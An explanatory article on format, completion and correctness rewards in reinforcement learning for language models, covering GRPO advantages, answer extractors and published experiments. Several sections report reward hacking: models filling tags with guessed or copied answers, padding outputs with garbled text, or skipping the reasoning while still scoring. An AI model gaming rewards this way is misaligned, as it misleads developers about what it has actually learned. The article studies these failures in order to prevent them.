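# Rewards for correct format and completed answers in reinforcement learning, and how they change model behaviour

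## How reinforcement learning scores a language model's output

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. It suits mathematics and programming well because a computer can check the result.

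Most of the score usually depends on whether the answer is right. Designers often add smaller rewards that don't depend on correctness, such as rewards for putting the answer where a program can find it, finishing before the length limit, or simply answering. The algorithm trains the model to increase the total score, so these smaller rewards also shape the model's behaviour.

### Policy, rollout and reward

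A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, or the whole run for an agent that calls tools over many turns. The reward is the rollout's numerical score.

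Training repeatedly samples several rollouts for one prompt, scores them, and changes the model's parameters to make the better-scoring rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. Training provides no worked solutions, so each update can act only on what the model itself produces. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with G rollouts per prompt, the chance of seeing a given kind of output at least once is at most G times its probability. For example, an approach that the model takes once in a thousand attempts will appear in at most 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts. On a hard problem, a well-formatted wrong answer is much more likely to appear than a correct one.

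The reward can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Some developers replace the human annotators with an AI judge. On checkable tasks, a short program can assign the reward by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for the later stages of training, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with rewards from such programs.

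A program takes little compute to run and always scores the same text the same way, but it checks only a narrow part of what makes an answer good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. The program also has to find the answer before it can score it. The code that does this is called the extractor, and it is where much of the trouble with format starts.

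### One problem, three outputs

Suppose a prompt contains the problem "A bakery makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. How many rolls are left?" The prompt also includes an instruction to put the final answer after four hash signs, the convention of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Here are three possible outputs.

| Output | What the extractor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
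| 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 70 = 26. `#### 26` | 26 | correct and well formed |
| 12 × 8 = 86, and 86 − 70 = 16. `#### 16` | 16 | wrong but well formed |
| 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 70 = 26, so 26 rolls are left. | nothing | malformed |

A human teacher would give the last output full marks, but the extractor looks for hash signs and the output has none, so the marking program treats it the same as a page of nonsense. The *GSM8K Example* in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, sets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an incorrect one and 0 for no answer. The output with the wrong answer, 16, therefore gets 0.1, while the one with the right answer, 26, gets 0 because the extractor doesn't find it.

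How often this happens depends on the extractor as well as the model. In the evaluations for *Tulu 3*, accepting three answer patterns instead of one on MATH, a set of competition problems, sometimes raised the same model's reported score by up to 10 points.

### Adding the terms together

The correctness reward is the part of the reward that depends on whether the final answer is right. A format reward depends only on whether the output has the required structure, which here means the hash signs and in other systems might mean a pair of tags or a valid data file. A completion reward depends only on whether the model finishes or gives an answer, right or wrong. Either term can be a penalty. A designer might, for example, take points off for truncation, the cutting off of a rollout that reaches its token or turn limit before it finishes. The usual way to combine the terms is a sum:

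total = correctness + *w* × format + *a* × completion

The weights *w* and *a* set how much each extra term counts. Suppose each check gives 1 or 0, the completion check tests only whether the model stopped by itself, *w* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.1. The first bakery output then scores 1.3, the second 0.3 and the malformed one 0.1. In verl's scheme, a single test replaces both extra terms, since an answer counts as given only if the extractor finds it. Its scores can be read as 0.1 for a findable answer and another 0.9 if that answer is correct.

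Real rewards often have more terms than this. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained a model to answer questions about images, with a weight of 1.0 on correctness, 0.1 on each of two format checks, and a penalty of 1 for a truncated rollout. A separately scaled term, ignored here, rewards the model for marking the right objects in the image. If each check scores 1 or 0, a correct, well-formed answer scores 1.2, a wrong but well-formed one scores 0.2, and a truncated rollout that passes neither format check scores −1. Moving from that truncated rollout to a finished but wrong answer therefore adds 1.2 points, more than the 1.0 added by making the answer correct. This may be sensible, since an answer that never arrives is no use to anyone, but it is not obvious from the weights.

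### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A total such as 0.3 does not yet tell the algorithm what to do. On a problem that the model nearly always solves, 0.3 is poor; on one that it never solves, 0.3 may be the best result available. Training algorithms therefore convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than some expected score. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the expected score with a second network that is typically about as large as the model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the others:

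advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

This subtraction and division together are group normalisation.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the first rollout and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the population standard deviation, is about 0.433. The first rollout's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same convention in a worked example with four completions. Software that divides the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four gets advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs and ranking.

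The algorithm then applies each rollout's advantage to every token in it. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable in their context, and a negative one makes them less so. GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and its original form also penalises the policy for diverging from a fixed reference model. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for another popular training library, reports that this penalty has a default weight of zero because several studies found it unnecessary.

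Because one number covers the whole rollout, the algorithm cannot credit only the part that earned it. If the second bakery output outscores its group because of its hash signs, the update also makes "12 × 8 = 86" more probable. Such accidental effects do not cancel within a single update, but they should partly cancel over many prompts, since both good and bad arithmetic will appear next to hash signs.

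If all four rollouts score 0, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. (Yang and colleagues, like many others, add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Early in training, a model that seldom solves a problem or seldom writes its answer in the expected place can produce such groups almost all the time, a condition known as a cold start. A small reward for format or completion makes the scores within a group differ, which restores the training signal and explains much of the appeal of extra reward terms. When there are several terms, though, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each one counts.

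### DeepSeek-R1 and the template it left

Shao and colleagues still used a learned reward model to score rollouts, with 64 rollouts per question. In January 2025, the same Chinese company reported using a plain sum of rule-based rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The paper describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first showing it human-approved solutions. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. An accuracy reward depended on the final answer. For mathematics, a result in a specified place, such as inside a box, was compared with the known solution, and for programming, the code was run on test cases. A format reward was given when the model enclosed its reasoning in the tags, so that people could see where the reasoning began and ended and study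 it. DeepSeek-AI added the two rewards with equal weight.

The company left learned reward models out of this training because it had found that they could be exploited in large-scale runs, and because retraining them would have required more computing power. Training used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, and the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That gain came from the whole training recipe, so the format term's contribution can't be determined from it.

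Other developers could soon copy this kind of reward in a few lines. Hugging Face's documentation includes short examples of a format reward and a correctness reward, each described as inspired by DeepSeek-R1, and its trainer adds multiple rewards together unless the user supplies weights. The format example gives 1.0 to a calculation inside the required tags and 0.0 to a correct calculation without them. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, still used the sum of format and correctness rewards to train a trillion-parameter model. Each reward was worth 0 or 1, so a wrong answer in the correct format earned half as much as a perfect answer.

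DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so for the later DeepSeek-R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance in a comparison with and without it, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people preferred the more readable text. A reward that ignores correctness can therefore be reasonable when the designer wants the behaviour for its own sake and accepts a small loss of accuracy to get it.

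### When the score and the goal part company

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wang and colleagues describe it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can compute, and the proxy that the training software computes instead. The two tend to rise together early in training, but as optimisation continues, the policy can move toward outputs that keep the proxy high while the true objective falls. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because if the policy happens to produce an output that scores well in an easy way, the update makes similar outputs more common.

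Format rewards give a model an obvious, easy way to earn points without solving the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that cheated this way because it earned points for format regardless of correctness. Bista calls this "answer-template hacking" and warns that it can occur when the format term has too much weight.

A milder and probably more common sign is a reward curve that no longer tracks accuracy. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used a reward that gave 2.0 points for a correct answer, 0.5 for format, 0.5 for containing a number and 0.1 for a non-empty answer block. A wrong answer that meets all the other requirements therefore scores 1.1 out of 3.1. On GSM8K, a model with 7 billion parameters reached the highest reward, but a model with 1.5 billion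 reached the highest accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that reward was not a fully reliable stand-in for accuracy on GSM8K. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models also differ in earlier training and output length, and nobody reran the experiment without the extra reward terms. On a set of science questions, the models ranked in the same order by reward and by accuracy.

The advantage formula gives a first hint of what a model learns when part of its reward ignores correctness. When some rollouts for a prompt are right and others wrong, a large correctness reward separates them, and small rewards for format and completion change little. When every rollout is wrong, only the format and completion rewards can differ, so the whole update favours answers that have the required format or merely reach the end. The model might learn the format this way and later fill it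 with correct answers, or it might learn only the format. The formula alone is not enough to tell which will happen.

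## Deciding whether a format reward is needed

A model may not need a format reward, because it may already write the required format or learn it from the correctness reward. In that case, the format reward mostly lets wrong answers earn points. Some teams carry the reward over from DeepSeek-R1-Zero without testing whether they need it. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), for example, adopts the 0-or-1 format reward and a modified version of the template it enforces.

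### Reasons to add one

One reason to use a format reward is that the extractor fails on malformed outputs. If most of a model's outputs are malformed, like the third bakery answer, the correctness reward is nearly always zero. A cold start is another reason.

The format may also matter to software other than the marking program. A search tool, for example, returns no result if it can't parse the model's request. *Atlas* (2026) describes a policy that directs other models and tools. Removing only the format reward from training lowered the policy's average score from 59.4% to 53.3%, with drops of 10 points on AIME 2024 and 7.4 on HumanEval, a programming test.

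A format reward seems to do little when the model already knows the format. In *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in videos, the training curves with and without the format reward were nearly identical because the starting model already supported the required tags. Results were mixed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which compares a reward for word overlap with the reference answer against the same reward plus format credit. The version with format credit scored higher on two of three random seeds and varied less between them, but the overlap reward alone produced the best single result. Three seeds are too few to settle which is better.

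### Start from what the model already writes

The simplest alternative to a format reward is a different prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extensive mathematical pretraining, on five mathematics benchmarks using three prompt formats. It averaged 38.2% with the question alone and 26.5% with the Qwen-Math template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box (`\boxed{}` in LaTeX). With the DeepSeek-R1 template, which uses two pairs of tags, it averaged 0.0%.

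The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1%, 24.2% and 7.9% in the same order. Liu and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning under each prompt, and with a suitable set of questions all three versions reached about 40%. A developer who started from the R1 template would therefore report a gain of about 32 points, and one who started from the bare question a gain of about 7, even though the trained models scored about the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mismatched template destroys ability that training then rebuilds. But the R1 template made Llama and DeepSeek base models, which have learned only to continue text, more likely to answer the question at all.

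Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reports a similar effect from a much smaller change. While reproducing a published training recipe on Qwen2.5-32B, the team found that asking for "Answer:" instead of the model's native boxed format introduced "syntactic friction". Prompts closer to the model's earlier training led to more stable reasoning.

With a suitable prompt, the correctness reward may be enough to teach the format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for everything else. Its base model was already likely to write well-formed answers, and early training quickly made this more likely. The extractor reads only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else scores 0. With a strict extractor like this, the correctness reward also rewards the format, but only when the answer is correct.

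### Check the extractor before blaming the model

Sometimes the model answers correctly but the extractor looks in the wrong place. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* describes tests of Qwen3 models with an extractor that searched for "Answer:". On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, scores were between 20 and more than 40 points below the published ones. The suspected cause was that these models put answers in a box even when not asked to. A designer who trained with that extractor could easily conclude from the low scores that the model was weak and needed a format reward.

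The same mistake can inflate the apparent benefit of training. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four released 7-billion-parameter models, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with their base models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code, but only 4.0 points on the same outputs with a single extractor that accepted an answer either in a box or in the text. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The figure was 77% when language models read the outputs instead. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because its base model already used the box when asked.

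A more lenient extractor is an obvious remedy, but it makes its own errors. A small experiment from June 2026 compared three extractors on 500 GSM8K outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. A language model that had matched a human's labels on 48 of 50 test cases identified the final answer in each output. Based on those answers, 140 outputs were correct and 360 were incorrect.

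| What the extractor accepts | Correct outputs missed (of 140) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 360) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right number anywhere in the output | 5 | 57 | 0.813 |
| The last number in the output | 12 | 5 | 0.938 |
| The number inside answer tags | 96 | 2 | 0.473 |

F1 combines the two kinds of error into one score, where 1 is best. Taking the last number was clearly the most faithful method here, but using it as the reward did not give the highest accuracy. After training with each extractor as the only reward, the model's accuracy on 50 test problems was 0.460 with the lenient extractor, 0.480 with the tag extractor and 0.320 with the last-number extractor, against 0.460 before training, when it always chose the most probable token. With sampled outputs, the lenient extractor came first and the tag extractor last. The ranking means little, because each extractor had only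 one run and a single problem changes accuracy by 0.02.

The effect on format is much larger. Training on the tag extractor alone raised the share of outputs with the required tags from 0.417 to 0.890, while training on the lenient extractor alone lowered it from 0.390 to 0.062. Both runs rewarded only correct answers, with no separate format reward, so the choice of extractor determined whether tag use rose or fell.

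In the run with the tag extractor, measured accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270. Dividing by the share of tagged outputs gives an accuracy among tagged answers of about 24% before training and 30% after, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement came from the model writing the tags more often.

If the deployed system needs the tags, training with a lenient extractor should include something else to preserve them. In the same experiment, a reward weighted 0.7 on lenient correctness and 0.3 on format raised format compliance from 0.390 to 0.838. Accuracy, scored on the last number in each response, rose from 0.258 to 0.325, almost the same as the 0.335 from lenient correctness alone. This is a good case for a format reward, though again it rests on one run.

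### Supervised examples and easier problems

A developer can also teach the format before reinforcement learning begins, by training the model to imitate solutions in that format, but the choice of solutions affects the result. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small on about 15,000 short worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The model started out much better than the untouched base model but reached a lower final accuracy, and 500 steps of imitation lowered it more than 100 did. The model also checked its work less often later in training.

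Imitating the model's own well-formed outputs seems safer than imitating fixed reference solutions. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already used the right format in 87.3% of its MATH-500 outputs. Imitating reference solutions raised this only to 88.7%, and accuracy fell from 61.7% to 51.3%. When the model repeatedly sampled new outputs and imitated only the well-formed ones, format compliance rose to 95.0% and accuracy to 71.3%. Reinforcement learning with a format reward gave similar results, with 96.3% format compliance and 70.1% accuracy.

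A format reward doesn't help much when the extractor can read the answers but they are all wrong. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task on which the base model never produced a correct answer. They tried methods that gave more frequent rewards, encouraged varied attempts or assigned credit more precisely. None of these got training started, but adding easier examples of the task did, with no change to the algorithm. They tested only one artificial task, but a format reward carries even less information about the solution than the rewards they tried.

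### What format reward alone teaches

In their main experiment, Xin and colleagues removed correctness from the reward. An output earned 1 if it contained a valid mathematical expression in a box and 0 otherwise, so a boxed "1" would earn the full reward on any problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt, and compared it with a copy trained on correctness.

For about 15 steps the two accuracy curves were almost the same. Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the improvement in this early phase to learning the format. (In their introduction, they claim more strongly that the first 15 steps produce over 85% of the total improvement.) The format-only model then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

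Their results for other base models vary a good deal. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another American competition. The last column is the gain from format reward divided by the gain from correctness reward.

| Base model | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
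| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with added mathematical training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

Much of the gain in the DeepSeek-Math-7B row was probably ability that the model already had but that the prompt or the answer extractor had hidden. Before training, the model solved only 1.0% of MATH-500 under the Qwen-Math template, which Xin and colleagues used for every model. Zeng and colleagues measured 19.4% for the same base model in their own setup.

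If malformed outputs count as wrong, about 71% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's well-formed outputs were correct before training (61.7% accuracy ÷ 87.3% well-formed), compared with about 73% after format-only training and about 78% after correctness training. By this rough estimate, the format reward mostly produced more answers that the extractor could read, while the correctness reward also increased the share of those answers that were correct.

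Xin and colleagues gave the base model and the format-only model 64 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, and both solved 94.0% of the problems at least once. They conclude that training mainly brings out knowledge the model already has, and they expect little gain where the base model is weak.

Adding a length reward, which peaked at half the maximum length and applied only to well-formed outputs, raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 56.8, above the 53.0 from correctness training. The shape of that reward was important. With a version that kept rising with length, used on top of a correctness reward, 52.9% of outputs hit the length limit by step 54 and performance fell sharply.

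In the June 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, format-only training raised compliance with the answer tags from 0.438 to 1.000. Accuracy, measured using the last number in the output, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

### What might explain the opposite results

The results differ partly because the experiments measured accuracy differently. Xin and colleagues prompted for a boxed answer and extracted the answer from the output, so measured accuracy could rise as more answers became readable. The last-number extractor could already read most answers without tags, so better formatting could do little to raise measured accuracy. This explains why the small model's score didn't rise, but not why it collapsed.

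The experimenter's explanation is that once every output has the tags, all rewards are equal, so the advantages vanish and nothing protects accuracy any longer. This can explain why accuracy never recovered, but it doesn't fit the timing of the initial drop well. Accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20, while compliance was climbing from 0.438 to 0.968 and groups still contained reward differences to learn from.

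A more likely cause, though still conjecture, is that the model learned to produce the tags without showing its working. Outputs were limited to 512 tokens, and one that skipped the working was less likely to reach the limit before closing the tags. The prompt also included an example with the number 42 inside the tags, and copying it would earn full reward on every problem. The check used by Xin and colleagues had the same loophole, since any valid expression would pass, but their model could usually earn the reward without exploiting it. It already wrote the box most of the time, usually after a full solution, so the update could reinforce the solution and the box together.

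The need for a format reward probably also depends on the base model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Lyu notes that rewarding the Qwen model merely for producing a box recovered about half of the gain from correct rewards, which is less than random rewards achieved.

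Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update amplifies habits the model already has. Another is that the model has memorized some of the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this and hypothesizes that uninformative rewards push the model toward retrieving stored answers. A third is that stronger models benefit more. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the competing experiments used different prompts, models and settings.

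Xin and colleagues tested two of these explanations on their own results. With the update limit switched off, their combined format and length reward still brought the average to 55.0. On three benchmarks that they consider free of memorised problems, format reward alone raised the average from 5.2 to 14.6, while correctness reward raised it to 16.3. Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole gain, but better formatting could, since a model that has learned to box its answers will do so on any benchmark.

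Chance may also have contributed to the small model's collapse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) repeats one random-reward procedure on OLMo-2 with 32 seeds. Three runs gained more than 10 points, and 15 ended at or below 5% accuracy. A format reward is not random, so the comparison is loose, but one seed is not enough to show what a reward usually does. The two experiments also differed in the amount of training data (100 problems against at least 7,500), model size and required format, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

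### Weak base models

Format rewards have a poor record with models that can barely follow instructions, which is where they are most tempting. In *COPO*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, with ordinary GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for a malformed one. After 300 steps the average reward was still below 0.1, with no upward trend. If every output had been well formed, the average would have been at least 0.1, so neither model had reliably learned the format.

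The instruction-trained version of the 0.5B model did learn the format within 40 steps. It then found no correct answers on that dataset, so most groups had zero advantage and learning stopped. The format reward worked as intended, but the model got no better at mathematics.

Size alone doesn't explain these failures. Zeng and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-0.5B base model by rewarding only correct answers, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 12.1% to 20.9%. They used a simpler prompt for weak models and matched the difficulty of their GSM8K and MATH problems to the model. Han and colleagues used a harder dataset and asked for "Answer:" on the last line, the unfamiliar form that Qwen Pilot warns about. Because both the prompt and the difficulty differed, we can't tell which mattered more. Han and colleagues suggest using easier data and doing some training before reinforcement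 learning.

A strict penalty can do more damage than a small bonus. In early 2025, Zeng and colleagues compared their correctness-only reward with one that gave −1 to any output without the required format. A correct answer in the wrong format then scored worse than a wrong answer in the required one. Llama-3.1-8B produced longer and longer outputs without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages correct attempts before the model has learned to format them. Their result is good evidence against harsh penalties but not strong evidence about a bonus of 0.1.

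### A decision procedure

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. No experiment has tested the procedure as a whole, and the sample sizes are rules of thumb.

1. Sample a few hundred outputs from the untrained model with the real training prompt. Have a person or a second, more tolerant extractor find the answers, and count how many the training extractor misses.
2. If the answers are there but the extractor misses them, change the prompt to request the form the model already prefers, or widen the extractor. Count again, including the wrong answers that the wider extractor now accepts.
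3. If the extractor reads the answers and nearly all are wrong, add easier problems.
4. If few outputs contain a usable answer in any form, train the model briefly on its own well-formed outputs. A small format bonus is an alternative only if well-formed outputs already turn up in some groups.
5. If most outputs have the right format and only the marking program needs it, leave the format reward out. A strict extractor will usually maintain the format.
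6. If other software or human readers need the structure, and the correctness reward doesn't preserve it, add a small format reward. Run the training with and without it on at least three seeds, and record compliance separately from accuracy, using an extractor that doesn't depend on the format. If the runs look the same, remove the term.

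## Writing the format check and joining it to the correctness reward

Rewarding format requires code that checks whether an output counts as well formed and code that combines the result with the correctness reward. Small choices in either can change which outputs score best.

### What loose and strict checks accept

Tang and colleagues compared two format checks while developing Ring-Zero, using a 104-billion-parameter model to save computing power. The looser check required one pair of tags around the reasoning, with the answer following as ordinary text. Outputs quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The team read the outputs and found that the model was giving its answer and then adding garbled text without stopping. The stricter check required a second pair of tags around the answer and an end marker after the last tag. This stopped the uncontrolled growth in length, and the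 team used the stricter check in every stage of training.

The loose check probably allowed the garbled text rather than causing it, since an output earned the same format reward with or without the garbled text. The pressure toward length may have come from the update used in Ring-Zero's first training stage. Tang and colleagues summed it over all tokens without dividing by the output's length, to encourage longer reasoning.

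Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, tried to prevent the same behaviour with a check that gave 1 to an output with no more than 70 characters after its boxed answer, and 0 to any other output. They found that this rule could cause early collapse and make the model much less accurate. They advise keeping format rewards simple and adding them to the correctness reward, which often worked best. They offer this as practical experience rather than a measured comparison.

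Strictness alone can't explain why one rule helped and the other hurt, because Ring-Zero's rule allows no text after the answer. The next table applies three checks to possible responses to the bakery problem, whose correct answer is 26. The last column adapts Ring-Zero's rule to boxed answers.

| Output | A box anywhere | At most 70 characters after the last box | End marker right after the box |
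|---|---|---|---|
| Working, boxed 26, end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working, boxed 26, "To check, 26 + 70 = 96, which is the number of rolls that the bakery made.", end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working, boxed 26, garbled text up to the length limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boxed 26 repeated up to the length limit | 1 | usually 1 | 0 |
| Boxed 1 with no working, end | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The character limit gives 0 to an output that adds a useful 74-character check after the answer, but it usually gives full credit to endless repetition, because the code measures from the last box. Whether this loophole contributed to the collapse is unknown. The end-marker rule directly tests whether the model stops, which is what the designer wants. It also gives 0 to the output with the added check, but a model can easily learn to put the check before the box. All three format checks accept the boxed 1 because none of them tests the content.

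Rules that require a closing tag or an end marker also fail every truncated output. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (the book cited earlier as *What Broke & Why*), describes a first run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Every output hit the 256-token limit and failed the check. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced truncation to about 3%, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. Rewriting the format check would not have helped, so it makes sense to measure truncation before changing the check.

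### Credit for each tag or for the whole format

An all-or-nothing check gives full credit to an output that meets every requirement and no credit to any other. Partial credit rewards an output even if it meets only some of the requirements. For prompts that ask for two pairs of tags, Lu and colleagues give 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. An output missing only the last closing tag scores 0.75, and one with all four tags in the wrong order scores 1. Lu and colleagues did not check the order because their models learned it anyway.

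*Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains a model to reason about videos at different lengths, uses a much stricter check. The output must match the whole pattern, with nothing outside the outer tags. An output that fails gets no format reward and scores −2.0 in a separate compliance term, where a valid output scores at most 0.5. One stray sentence after the closing tag can lower the compliance score alone by up to 2.5 points.

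Partial credit is most useful at a cold start. If some rollouts have two of the four tags and others have three, scoring each tag gives GRPO a difference to learn from, while an all-or-nothing check gives them all 0. Once the model nearly always writes the full structure, the two methods give almost the same scores.

A format check can also count how often a tag or box appears. Lu and colleagues give no credit for a duplicated tag, and *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), which trains a small model to answer questions about videos, also requires each of its four tags to appear only once. Verma's extractor returns an answer only if the output contains exactly one box. This keeps a model from offering two candidate answers, but it also rejects a correct solution that boxes an intermediate result.

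Many small rewards can add up to more than the designer expects. Besides the rewards described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues gave 0.5 on GSM8K for having all the tags and 0.1 for a non-empty reasoning block. A wrong answer that passes every other check earns 1.7 of a possible 3.7 points. Two of the terms, worth 0.5 each, largely test the same structure. The balance is worse on their programming task, where passing all the tests earns 1.0, while a program that fails them can earn up to 2.1 for its tags, valid syntax, complexity and non-empty reasoning.

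Lu and colleagues also show a case where the format reward was necessary. To vary how the model reasoned, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 prompt templates, each with its own check. Templates with no required structure had a constant format reward of 1, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. When they kept the templates but removed the format rewards, the model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions. Training collapsed at about 1,500 steps, whereas the full method was still improving after 2,000. This is good evidence for using a format reward when the aim is a variety of formats, but weaker evidence for using one when training with a single format.

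### Checking that there is some reasoning

A model can write every required tag and put almost nothing between them. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in several languages, and gave the format reward only if the reasoning section had at least 100 characters. They set this minimum to stop the model from writing a few words and jumping to the answer.

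Such a minimum is crude. In the bakery problem, a complete solution, "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 70 = 26.", has 30 characters and would fail, while copying out the question twice takes 147 characters and would pass. When Wu and colleagues removed the format reward, they saw models skip steps, repeat themselves or add irrelevant text, especially with the smallest model and in languages such as Thai and Swahili. Because they removed every part of the reward at once, the experiment doesn't show whether the length minimum helped.

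Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to detect missing reasoning more directly. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and penalised two kinds of output. The first kind states the answer inside the reasoning tags without reasoning toward it. A separate model measures how similar the reasoning text is to phrases such as "the correct answer is", and if the similarity passes a threshold, the reward drops by 0.5 times the similarity. The second kind puts the reasoning before the tags, and receives a fixed penalty with a weight of 0.3 if the opening text exceeds a word limit. The correctness reward has a weight of 1.0.

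The table compares how models trained with and without these penalties did on 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The training questions also came from MedQA, but the MMLU-Pro questions were new to the models. The hacking rate is the share of outputs that showed either behaviour.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Hacking rate without | Hacking rate with |
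|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MedQA | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The penalties clearly changed Qwen's outputs. The results for Llama are mixed, and its hacking rate on MedQA was only 0.03 before any of this training. A bigger problem is that Tarek and Beheshti measured hacking with the same similarity test and word limit they used for the penalties. A lower rate shows that the model learned to avoid triggering them, which could mean better reasoning or just different wording.

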